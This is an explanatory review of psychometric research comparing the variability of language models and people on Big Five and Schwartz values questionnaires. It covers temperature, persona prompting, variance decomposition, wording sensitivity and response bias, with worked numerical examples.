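# Do language models vary more or less than people in personality and values?

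## What is compared, and how spread is measured

Psychologists use questionnaires to measure how people differ in personality and values. A large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, can answer the same questionnaires, and researchers have given them to more than a hundred models. Some researchers report that models are far more alike than people are, while others find that models differ more than people do, or in ways that people rarely do. Part of the disagreement is about the models themselves, and part arises because studies compare different things but use the same name for them.

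The questionnaires are meant to measure dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in a certain way across many situations, such as agreeableness or a preference for security. Something can have a disposition in this sense whether or not it has inner experience.

### Why a model's answers vary

Developers build a language model in two stages. They first train it to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a personality question with an answer or with another question. In the second stage, post-training, developers train the base model further on example answers and rewards until it behaves as an assistant. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, attribute a model's questionnaire answers both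 to language patterns learned from text and to the later instruction training and safety constraints. The prompt also influences the answers.

At each step of writing, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. Suppose a model has to rate itself from 1 to 5, and gives the answer 3 a probability of 0.6 and the answer 4 a probability of 0.4. At temperature 1 the software draws in those proportions, so 40 percent of answers are a 4. At a lower temperature T it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to 1, which makes the most probable answer more likely. The share of 4s falls to 31 percent at temperature 0.5 and to 12 percent at 0.2. At 0 every answer should be a 3, but Lin (2025) points out in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research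 in psychology* that answers can still vary because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic, changes to the provider's machines and unannounced updates to the model.

When a researcher gives a model the same prompt repeatedly, each answer is a sampling run. The researcher partly controls how much the runs vary by setting the model's temperature, and human surveys have no equivalent setting. A low temperature does not guarantee consistent answers. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set the temperature at 0.2 and had two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, predict the emoji in each tweet five times. For more than half of the tweets, the five answers did not all match, although both models were highly consistent on mathematics.

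Instructions also change a model's answers. A model can represent many characters, or personas, human and otherwise, and speak as them. Post-training makes one of them, the Assistant, the default. Persona prompting means instructing the model to answer as a described person. In *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method, which combines demographic facts such as age, gender and education with psychological ones such as a personality profile or values. By varying these details, a researcher can simulate many respondents with one model. Li and colleagues also warn against confusing this simulation with measuring the model itself, since the two need different standards of evaluation.

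Spread can also be measured between models, whose developers use different training texts and different post-training. Shao and colleagues gave seven questionnaires to nine models, five times in Chinese and five times in English, and found that runs of the same model were much more alike than runs of different models. Models from the same developer were not always similar. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from Anthropic, had nearly overlapping profiles, but the profiles of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were clearly different.

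### What the questionnaires ask

Most of the personality studies use a Big Five inventory, which scores openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Respondents rate how well each of a series of short statements fits them, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) gives "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" as examples from the neuroticism scale. The second is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less of the trait, so scorers flip the answer before averaging. Inventories vary considerably in length. The 120-item version analysed in *Personality traits across countries* (Kajonius and Mac Giolla, 2017) scores each trait from 24 answers, four for each of six narrower facets, such as orderliness.

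Human scores on these scales tend to cluster in the middle and thin out towards both ends. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a member from the group's average. Scoring advice in *Johnson's IPIP-NEO 120 data repository* counts anyone within half a standard deviation of the average as "average". On a bell curve, about 38 percent of people fall within that range and 31 percent fall on either side. Among the 130,602 people from 22 countries in Kajonius and Mac Giolla's data, neuroticism had the lowest average and varied most, while agreeableness had the highest average and varied least. A model that scores high on agreeableness therefore leans in the same direction as people do.

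For values, the common framework is psychologist Shalom Schwartz's, which distinguishes ten: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. These are arranged in a circle, where neighbouring values such as power and achievement are compatible, and opposite values such as power and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) conflict. Schwartz's *A Repository of Schwartz Value Instruments* presents four questionnaires for measuring them, including a 21-item version that the European Social Survey uses. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) explains that each item describes a fictional person, and respondents indicate how much they identify with that person. One item describes somebody who wants to be rich and own expensive things. Some respondents identify with nearly every person described, so researchers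 often subtract each respondent's own average from their scores, which leaves the relative priority they give each value.

### Location, spread and dimension

Calling models "narrower" or "wider" than people combines comparisons of location, spread, and the dimensions along which each group varies. Location is where a group's average lies. Spread is how far its members lie from that average. Two groups with the same location and spread can still vary along different dimensions, as when the members of one differ mainly in sociability and those of the other mainly in orderliness.

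The standard measure of spread is variance, the average squared distance between each member's score and the group's average. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Here is an invented example, with one trait scored from 1 to 5.

| | Scores | Average | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Five models | 4.3, 4.4, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 | 4.5 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

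The models' standard deviation is one fifth of the people's, so "narrower" is correct. But the models' average is 1.5 points above the human average, which is more than two human standard deviations, and the lowest model scores higher than the highest person. If a researcher measures distance from the *human* average, the mean squared distance is 2.27 for the models and 0.50 for the people, so the same ten scores make the models look more than four times as varied. Almost all of that 2.27 comes from the difference between the two averages (1.5 squared, or 2.25), and only 0.02 comes from spread among the models.

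The law of total variance states that a population's total variance equals the variance of its group averages plus the average variance within the groups, both weighted by group size. For the five people and five models combined, the total variance is 0.82, of which 0.56 comes from the difference between the two group averages and 0.26 from differences within the groups. A group can be almost anything, such as a country, a model run many times, or a person observed on many occasions.

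Kajonius and Mac Giolla found that differences between countries accounted for less than 2 percent of the variance in people's personality scores, so nearly all the variation was among people within the same country. Their respondents were volunteers who took an English-language test on the web, and they may be more alike across countries than the general populations are. Even so, a group of models that differed only as much as national averages do would be very uniform compared with individual people.

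The two parts can also change independently. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares the survey answers of real people with those of two models given the same people's attributes, including country and personal values. In people, those attributes accounted for 19 percent of the variance in answers. In the models, the variance they accounted for equaled 62 percent (Gemini) and 47 percent (GPT-5-mini) of the human variance. Because all three figures use human variance as the unit, the higher figures for the models mean that simulated people with different profiles differed more from one another than the matching real people did. If each model's figure were a share of its own total variance, it could also rise merely because members of a group had become more alike, which shrinks the total.

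Dimensions can be seen only by looking at more than one trait. Suppose two opposing traits, such as a taste for novelty and an attachment to routine, have a correlation of −0.8 among people. (A correlation runs from −1, where one score falls exactly as the other rises, through 0 to 1, where they rise together.) If scores follow a bell curve, about 16 percent of people score at least one standard deviation above average on novelty, and about 16 percent do on routine. If the traits were unrelated, about 25 people in 1,000 would score that high on both. With a correlation of −0.8, fewer than one in 1,000 does. A model that scored that high on both would therefore be very unusual among people, even though each score is common on its own.

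Meyer and colleagues found a real example of this pattern within a single trait. They averaged each respondent's answers to the 33 ordinary neuroticism items and, separately, to the 27 reverse-keyed items, without reversing their scores. Among 20,993 people, the two averages correlated at −0.82, as expected, since people who say they worry tend not to say they keep their cool. Among 56 models, the correlation was +0.68. Meyer and colleagues attribute the positive correlation to response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale regardless of the item's content.

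Researchers can also measure how many separate dimensions a group's variation has. One measure is the participation ratio, which ranges from 1, when all the differences lie along a single dimension, to the number of questions, when the differences are spread equally over that many unrelated dimensions. On 15 survey questions, *Answering the persona, not the person* gives a ratio of 9.67 for people and just over 5 for each of the two models. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents, found a similar pattern. Among people, 4 of 12 pairs of subscales (33 percent) were too closely related to count as distinct measures, compared with an average of 67 percent for the models.

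A wide spread does not rule out such flatness. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, illustrate this with a set of points that all lie on one winding line. The line passes close to 89 percent of the people in the human cloud, yet a single number is enough to locate any point on it.

### What counts as one person

In a human survey, each respondent is one person, but treating a language model as one respondent needs justification. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* that it is unclear whether a model should count as an individual or a population. They treat each model as an individual, run it five times, and leave out statistics that need a proper sample of individuals, because it is unclear how to construct one from models.

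Meyer and colleagues also treat each model as one respondent, but other researchers do not. Xiao and colleagues count each persona as a person, and compare 1,144 personas played by one model with 2,058 people. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) draws 60 "LLM-participants" from every model. Zhang and colleagues put 150,000 queries to each model and compare the distribution of its answers with the populations of countries.

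*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the measured spread depends on what counts as a person. Seven models filled in a 12-item questionnaire on attention-deficit symptoms, scored from 0 to 36, while playing a person with low, moderate or high symptoms, or with no persona. Each combination ran 50 times, under three wordings of the prompt. The persona accounted for 92.3 percent of the variance, the wording for 0.5 percent and the choice of model for 0.3 percent, which left 6.8 percent for differences between runs and anything else unexplained. This population is therefore highly varied if each persona counts as a person, but nearly uniform if each model does. The persona's share is large largely because the low, moderate and high personas were so far apart, averaging 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0 points, that they left little variance for other sources to explain.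 The spread between runs also differed by model. Without a persona, the standard deviation was 0.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.3 for DeepSeek V3.2.

Each candidate unit has a defect. If the unit is the model, the sample is small and its members are related, as the two near-identical Claude profiles show. The population they represent is also hard to identify. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) makes this point about a single saved version of a model, which, unlike a human participant drawn from a population of brains, is not drawn from a population of systems. Researchers therefore have to choose the unit of inference on principle, because the data cannot settle the choice.

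Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, object to treating personas as the counterpart of people, because a persona is a fixed text, even when it includes an age, a job and opinions. A real person is formal with colleagues and relaxed with friends, and how their behaviour shifts is part of what distinguishes them from other people. Harry and Feng therefore divide variance into a part between persons, a part within persons that the situation brings out, and noise. A model with a fixed persona can still react to a new situation, but its reaction depends only on the profile and the situation, so the simulated behaviour of any two people who share a profile would shift in the same way, apart from chance. Harry and Feng prove, under two stated assumptions, that a more detailed profile or a larger model does not remove this limit. They have not yet shown that their own alternative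 does better on this point, because the person-specific signal was near zero in every system they tested.

Runs are the easiest unit to collect and the easiest to misuse. Lin compares them to the sentences in a reading experiment, where a participant who reads 40 sentences supplies 40 observations but is still one participant. Analysing runs as if they were independent people is pseudoreplication, and it makes results look far more certain than they are. One remedy is to weight the runs so that each model counts as one respondent. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses 15 runs from each of 25 models and gives each run a weight of one fifteenth, so its 375 rows of data count as 25 respondents.

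Repeated runs of a model have a human counterpart, because people also vary from one moment to the next. Lindner, Stieger and colleagues (2023), in *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality*, had 962 people report on their behaviour and surroundings four times a day for six days. In data of this kind, according to *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, only 18 to 33 percent of the variance in momentary Big Five states is between people, and the rest is within them. However, a person's circumstances change during the day, while runs of a model start from the same prompt and differ only by chance. A set of runs is therefore more like one person answering the same question repeatedly.

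## The same question asked many times

When researchers give one model the same prompt many times, its answers usually vary much less than the answers of different people. Raising the temperature often makes little difference. But changing the wording or order of the questions can shift a model's answers a great deal, and some researchers conclude from this that models are less stable than people.

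### Ratings on a fixed scale

In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) compared 108 people with one model, Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote 60 sentences like "Mike can bake a cake", adding "even" to half and "only" to the other half, and asked for a rating of the person's ability from 1 to 5. The model rated each sentence 20 times at temperature 1 under each of four layouts of the scale. People gave the "even" sentences an average of 2.07 and the "only" sentences 4.31. The model's averages were 1.41 and 5.00, and all 2,400 of its ratings of "only" sentences were 5s.

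Brousse and Radpour then varied the temperature from 0 to 2 for some of the sentences, again with 20 samples at each setting. The answers hardly changed, though they give no figures for this test. Temperature can have so little effect when a model strongly favors one answer. Suppose it gives the answer 5 a probability of 0.9999 and the answer 4 a probability of 0.0001. At temperature 2, the software takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. This raises the probability of a 4 to about 0.01, so the model would still answer 5 about 99 times out of 100.

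The model's extreme average also limits its spread, because a group can average 5.00 on a five-point scale only if every answer is a 5. The difference in averages therefore accounts for some of the difference in spread here. The task is about interpreting sentences, so it is only indirect evidence about dispositions.

In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied how strongly people express emotions such as pride, guilt and friendliness, which is closer to personality. The human data came from 598 European Americans and Latin Americans, who rated 12 emotions in four everyday situations on a scale from 1 to 6. Six models answered the same questions in the role of someone from the United States, Mexico or Chile, 190 times for each question and role.

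To measure how much of the scale each group used, Bhattacharyya and colleagues calculated the effective number of answer options. If *p* is the share of answers that an option receives, the formula is

N = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*),

where the sum runs over all the options. The part in brackets is the Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable an answer is. If respondents choose N options equally often, each share is 1/N, the entropy is ln N, and the exponential turns it back into N. Uneven shares give a lower number. For example, if half the answers are a 3, 30 percent are a 4 and 20 percent are a 5, the entropy is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 1.03, and exp(1.03) is 2.8. The table shows this and three other invented cases.

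| Shares of the six answers (percent) | Entropy | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 50, 30, 20, 0, 0, 0 | 1.03 | 2.8 |
| 35, 25, 15, 10, 10, 5 | 1.61 | 5.0 |
| 16.7 each | 1.79 | 6.0 |

For the United States, the average was 2.79 for the models and 4.94 for people, which is close to the difference between the second and third rows. The models used slightly more of the scale when they played Mexicans (3.3) and Chileans (3.23), but people in both groups reached 5.26. However, Phi 4 and Qwen 3 matched or exceeded human diversity for friendly feelings when they played Latin Americans. The effective number ignores the order of the options, so it cannot replace the standard deviation. It is 2 for a group split evenly between 1 and 6, and also for a group split evenly between 3 and 4.

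The six models' ratings also resembled one another more than they resembled people's, with an average correlation of 0.72 between models and 0.47 between models and people. These correlations reflect which emotions received high ratings in which groups, so the models shared a pattern that partly differed from the human one.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also raised each model's temperature to the highest setting at which it still wrote coherently. For most models the effective number did not change significantly. It rose for DeepSeek R1 and most of all for Qwen 3, but Qwen's score for agreement with the human findings fell from 4 to 1 on a scale from −9 to 9. A higher temperature can spread answers out without correcting a wrong average. In one persistent error, all six models portrayed European Americans as expressing emotions that connect people, such as friendliness, more strongly than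 emotions that assert the self, such as pride. European Americans themselves reported the reverse.

*Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (Nguyen and Rosseel, 2025) compared the spread of human and model ratings tweet by tweet. The study collected 19 to 24 human ratings of each tweet and aimed for the same number from each of 12 models. Raters scored, for example, how formal a tweet seemed from 0 to 100 when it contained "nvr" or "never". The typical standard deviation for a single tweet was 17.4 among people, 6.7 for GPT-5 and 5.5 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. GPT-5's average ratings tracked the human averages well, with a correlation of about 0.85 across formality, carefulness and the writer's apparent age. But tweets that people disagreed about were only slightly more likely to receive varied ratings from GPT-5 (a correlation of 0.24), so the variation across its runs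 was not just a smaller version of human disagreement.

### Open-ended text

Models also repeat themselves when responding to open-ended requests. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 such requests from real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 responses to each from 25 models. They used an embedding model to convert each response into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. They measured the similarity of two responses by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and near 0 if the texts are unrelated.

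When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth. Jiang and colleagues call this repetition within models and similarity between them the "Artificial Hivemind". They tried min-p, a sampling method intended to increase diversity, at temperature 2. It removed some of the most extreme repetition, but 61 percent of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They do not identify the cause, but they cite earlier work linking such repetition to post-training and to training on machine-written text.

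Jiang and colleagues compare their results with the similarity of responses to *different* requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is too low, since any two texts on the same topic will be more alike than that. They looked at pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after this correction.

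Similarity scores are therefore a poor guide to how many ideas models have, but counting ideas directly is also difficult. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the 750 responses compared it to a river. The effective number of comparisons, calculated with the formula above, was 6.2. But some responses gave several metaphors, and among the 617 that gave just one, the effective number was only 1.9. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so these results overstate how repetitive models are in general.

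Neither study compares models with people given the same requests. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a group of people might converge on that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small human sample but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The studies therefore show that models repeat themselves and one another, but not how much more they do so than people would.

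The wording of the request made more difference than min-p did. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models that they were poets known for startling imagery that avoids clichés, the participation ratio (the measure of separate dimensions) of the pooled responses rose from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, so much of the added variety may have been in phrasing.

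### Changing the wording or the order

Models look less steady when researchers change the order or wording of the questions. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. They gave each model the same personality questionnaires in 250 random orders and, separately, in 100 paraphrased versions. The temperature was 0, so random word choice explains little of the variation. Each model's earlier answers stayed in its context, so a new order changed the text before almost every item.

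Larger models were steadier, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on five-point items. A standard deviation of 0.3 is fairly small, since an item that receives a 4 in nine orders out of ten and a 5 in the tenth has exactly that. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour, but they did not give people the reordered or paraphrased questionnaires. The spread in the human norms they show for reference is between different people.

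Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, separate variation due to wording from variation due to repetition. They had four models complete a Chinese Big Five questionnaire 100 times in its original wording and 100 times in each of three rewritten versions, one of which recast the items as descriptions of another person. Scores run from 12 to 60. GPT-4o's results for conscientiousness were as follows.

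| Version | Average score | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.12 | 1.38 |
| Rewritten version 1 | 52.35 | 5.51 |
| Rewritten version 2 | 57.42 | 1.70 |
| Rewritten version 3 | 48.72 | 3.74 |

Runs of the same version had a standard deviation of only 1.2 to 2.3 points, but the versions' averages were up to 8.7 points apart. If each version counts equally, the law of total variance divides the total into the variance of the four averages, which is 10.5, and the average variance between runs, which is 3.1. The wording therefore accounts for 77 percent of the variation. The same calculation gives 41 percent for GPT-4o's extraversion scores. A researcher who used only the original questionnaire would see only the variation between runs, which is the smaller part for conscientiousness.

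In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked whether such variation is large enough to hide the differences between models. They gave 12 models ten questions from international values surveys, on subjects such as the importance of God and trust in other people. They kept the questions the same but varied the instructions before them, both in tone (neutral, friendly or combative) and in wording, such as "an average person" or "a typical individual". For each model and question, they added the standard deviation across runs to the standard deviation across instructions, then divided the sum by the standard deviation of the models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, meaning that the noise in one model's answers was larger than the typical difference between models.

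That count is on the high side, as Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge, because independent sources of noise combine by adding their variances. If two sources are each 0.6 times as large as the spread between models, adding them directly gives 1.2, but adding their variances and taking the square root (√(0.6² + 0.6²)) gives 0.85. The effect of tone also varied widely between models. Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on a map of national values, which is comparable to the gaps between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1.

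Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the clearest example of a model whose answers stay the same across repeated runs but change with the instructions. Nguyen and Ahmad ran it at settings that removed all randomness, so its answers never varied between runs. Across different instructions, its ratings of how justifiable homosexuality is had a standard deviation of 1.2 on a ten-point scale.

There is less evidence on whether people would be steadier under the same changes. Wang and colleagues report that, in a second experiment with both people and models, the models were inconsistent across versions of the questionnaire and highly sensitive to wording. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, cites earlier work in which models reacted to wording changes that did not change people's answers. In that work, models also did not show human-like response biases, so people and models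 may differ both in which changes affect them and in how strongly they react.

### Steady answers, unsteady questions

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that wording affects models' answers on tasks that have correct answers, as it does on questionnaires. Overall, answers to two wordings of a task disagreed more often than two answers to the same wording, though in some settings the rates were about the same. Spreading five attempts over five wordings, instead of sampling one wording five times, raised the chance that at least one attempt succeeded by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance that all five succeeded by 0.5 to 11.3 points.

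*Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how prompts affect test results, divides the total variance into three parts:

total variance = variance between items + average variance between wordings of an item + average variance between runs of a wording.

Repeating one prompt measures only the variance between runs. A model can give almost the same answer on every run and still vary a lot between wordings, because each wording can make a different answer very probable.

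A temperature of 0 can make a model look perfectly consistent when a question is repeated, yet exaggerate a tiny effect of wording, because it hides how close the choice between answers was. Suppose a model gives the answer 4 a probability of 0.51 and the answer 5 a probability of 0.49. At temperature 0, it answers 4 every time. If a paraphrase moves 0.02 of that probability from 4 to 5, the model answers 5 every time. At temperature 1, the same paraphrase would raise the average answer by only 0.02.

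Near-ties explain only part of the variation. Tosato and colleagues found a correlation of 0.47 between models' uncertainty about each answer and how much the answers varied. They also compared models that wrote out their reasoning with versions that did not, this time at temperature 0.6. Reasoning generally made models more certain of the final answer, yet the answers varied more from run to run. Tosato and colleagues explain that models wrote different justifications in different runs, which led to different conclusions, even though each justification made one answer very probable.

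The share of variation that comes from repeated runs rather than from different prompts also depends on the task. On creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10 to 34 percent of the variance in output to differences between runs of the same model. On psychological questionnaires, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) finds that models' personality scores are more stable than their symptom scores.

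### The right human comparison for sampling runs

Most of the human figures in this section measure disagreement between different people, whereas repeated runs of a model are more like one person answering many times. Nguyen and Rosseel warn against treating the two as equivalent, as do Brousse and Radpour. A model that behaved like one person would still seem to vary little compared with 108 people.

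Comparing a model with one person requires data from people who answered the same questions twice. Wang and colleagues have such data from 60 people, who completed the questionnaires twice, two weeks apart. For the original Big Five questionnaire, the correlations between the two occasions ranged from 0.76 for agreeableness to 0.90 for neuroticism. They conclude that models fluctuate more than people because an individual person's variance was close to zero and the models' variance was not.

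The data do not support this conclusion, because a high correlation shows only that people's fluctuations are small compared with the differences between people, which can be large. If the spread of scores is the same on both occasions and the fluctuations are independent, the variance within a person is (1 − *r*) times the total variance of people's scores, where *r* is the correlation. If the scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, or two thirds of a scale point per item, the total variance is 64 and the variance within a person is between 6 and 15, depending on the trait.

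On the same questionnaire, the variance between runs was 1.4 to 5.1 for GPT-4o, 1.7 to 5.9 for DeepSeek and 8.4 to 11.9 for Llama 3.1-8B. On these assumptions, the two large models were steadier than a person retested after two weeks, and the small model was about as steady. If the human standard deviation were only 5 points, the variance within a person would be 2.4 to 5.9, about the same as for the large models. A person's mood and circumstances can also change in two weeks, so retesting probably overstates how much their answers would vary under identical conditions.

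Variation over a single day is much larger. Only 18 to 33 percent of the variance in people's momentary Big Five states is between people, so the typical fluctuation within a person is 1.4 to 2.1 times as large as the typical difference between people's averages. Questionnaire scores can still be stable because a questionnaire asks how someone usually behaves, and fluctuations largely cancel out in an average. For example, if 25 percent of the variance in single moments is between people, and the moments are independent, that share rises to 93 percent for averages of 40 moments. In 2001, the psychologist William Fleeson argued for treating a trait as a distribution of momentary states.

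However, a person's circumstances change during the day, while the prompt stays the same across sampling runs. Daily variation in a person is therefore best compared with a model's variation across many different conversations and tasks, rather than across repeated runs. The right comparison for a model given a paraphrased questionnaire is a person who answers both versions. Variation between people is best compared with variation between models, or between personas if the researcher wants to simulate a population.

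Researchers should compare runs with different people only when they use the runs as substitutes for survey respondents. Bhattacharyya and colleagues have this use in mind, and for that purpose an effective number of 2.8 options instead of 4.9 is a real defect, whatever its cause. To find out whether models differ from one another as much as people do, a researcher should first average each model's answers over both runs and wordings. Otherwise the choice of a single wording can exaggerate or hide differences between models.

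## Big Five tests given to hundreds of models

In 2026, three research groups gave Big Five questionnaires to language models. Their findings are mostly compatible, though they seem to conflict because each group divided up the variation differently. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, in *Personality Without Persons?*, tested 244 models and found very little difference between them. Meyer and colleagues tested 56 and found clear differences, but attributed most of them to response bias rather than personality. Shao and colleagues tested nine and found that a classifier could identify the model from its answers about four times out of five.

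### What the other 97 percent could be

Zierahn and colleagues first checked whether the items in five Big Five inventories make sense for a language model. The original items did not pass, but versions adapted for models did. (Meyer and colleagues give "I like to go to parties" as an example of an item that only applies to someone with a body.) Zierahn and colleagues then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families of related models. Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the total variance in scores.

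The other 97 percent is variation within individual models. A model can score higher on one trait than on another, answer two items about the same trait differently, or change its answers between runs or wordings. The share due to differences between models depends on which of these the total includes.

Differences between traits can be especially large. For example, most of the models that Shao and colleagues tested scored fairly high on conscientiousness and fairly low on neuroticism. Here is an invented example in which such differences dominate.

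| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between traits | 0.96 |
| Differences between models on the same trait | 0.03 |
| Differences between runs of the same model | 0.01 |

The variation totals 1.00, so models account for 3 percent of it. If a researcher analyses one trait at a time, the first row drops out and models account for 0.03 / 0.04, or 75 percent. The same answers can therefore support both "models hardly differ" and "the model explains most of the variation".

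Differences between people could also account for a small share of the variance in answers. Suppose the five traits are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.6 among people (a variance of 0.36). A person's average across all five then has a variance of 0.36 / 5 = 0.07, because high and low scores partly cancel. If individual answers have a variance of 1.2, differences in this average make up 6 percent of the total. The 3 percent for models would show that they are more alike than people only if the same calculation gave people a much larger share.

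*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) gives a full breakdown of the variance in measurements of preferences rather than personality. It scored five models' preferences for 15 outcomes with five instruments, five times each. Differences between the models' preferences made up 2.7 percent of the variance. Residual variation between repetitions made up 31.1 percent, and differences in which outcomes the instruments favored, regardless of the model, made up 29.7 percent. The analysis first removed each model's average level, so the 2.7 percent is not comparable with the 3 percent for personality. It does show that the models' share can be small while noise and the effects of the instrument are large. Even the average of all 25 measurements had an estimated reliability of only 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1.

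### Separating trait from response bias

Meyer and colleagues asked what the differences between models consist of, however large or small they are. They used a 300-item Big Five inventory and put each item to the model in a fresh conversation, at temperature 0. Their equation for one respondent's answer to one item is

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε.

Here *x* is the answer, *m* is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), and θ (theta) is the respondent's level of the trait. The keying *k* is +1 for an ordinary, forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias *b* is positive if the respondent tends to answer towards the high end of the scale and negative if towards the low end. ε is noise specific to that answer.

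Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. The forward-keyed items then average m + (θ − m) + b, or θ + b. Before reverse-scoring, the reverse-keyed items average m − (θ − m) + b, or 2m − θ + b. A higher trait level θ raises the first average and lowers the second, whereas a higher bias b raises both.

Suppose a respondent averages 3.8 on the forward-keyed neuroticism items, such as "I worry about things", and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones, such as "I keep my cool". Half the difference between the averages gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

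θ = 3 + (3.8 − 3.4) / 2 = 3.2

b = (3.8 + 3.4) / 2 − 3 = 0.6

This respondent is close to the middle on neuroticism but clearly tends to agree with items. A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would report a neuroticism score of 3.8, while one who used only the reverse-keyed items would flip the 3.4 to 2.6 and report someone fairly calm. Meyer and colleagues found such contradictions across their models, so a researcher could produce almost any profile by choosing which items to use.

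The same reasoning shows what causes the differences within a group. Let *t* be how far a respondent's trait is above the group average, and *u* how far their bias is above the group average. Their forward average then exceeds the group's by u + t, and their reverse average exceeds it by u − t. The product of these is

(u + t)(u − t) = u² − t².

Covariance is the average of this product over all respondents. The average of u² is the variance of the bias and the average of t² is the variance of the trait, so

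covariance = bias variance − trait variance.

The covariance and correlation are negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. The table gives the correlations for 20,993 people and for the models. Five models gave the same answer to every item, so the last column leaves them out.

| Trait | People | All 56 models | 51 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
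| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

To turn a correlation into a percentage, Meyer and colleagues assume that trait and bias are independent. Each of the two averages then has a variance equal to trait variance plus bias variance, and the correlation *r* is

r = (bias variance − trait variance) / (bias variance + trait variance).

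Rearranging this gives (1 + r) / 2 as the share of variation due to bias. For neuroticism, the share is (1 + 0.68) / 2, or 84 percent, in models and (1 − 0.82) / 2, or 9 percent, in people. Across the five traits, bias accounts for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models and 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people. Without the five constant models, the range for models is still 78 to 87 percent. These percentages assume independence, but the sign of the covariance does not depend on that assumption.

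In 2023, *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* had already reported that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. But Meyer and colleagues did not find a general tendency to agree. Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. The researchers take this as evidence against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as the cause. In Braun's tests on 37,975 variations of survey-style questions, cited in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), models leaned towards "No" in English.

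Response bias can also make a questionnaire look more reliable than it is. Psychologists often judge a scale by whether its items correlate, since scores on items that measure the same trait should rise and fall together. If all the items are forward-keyed, a tendency to agree also makes their scores correlate.

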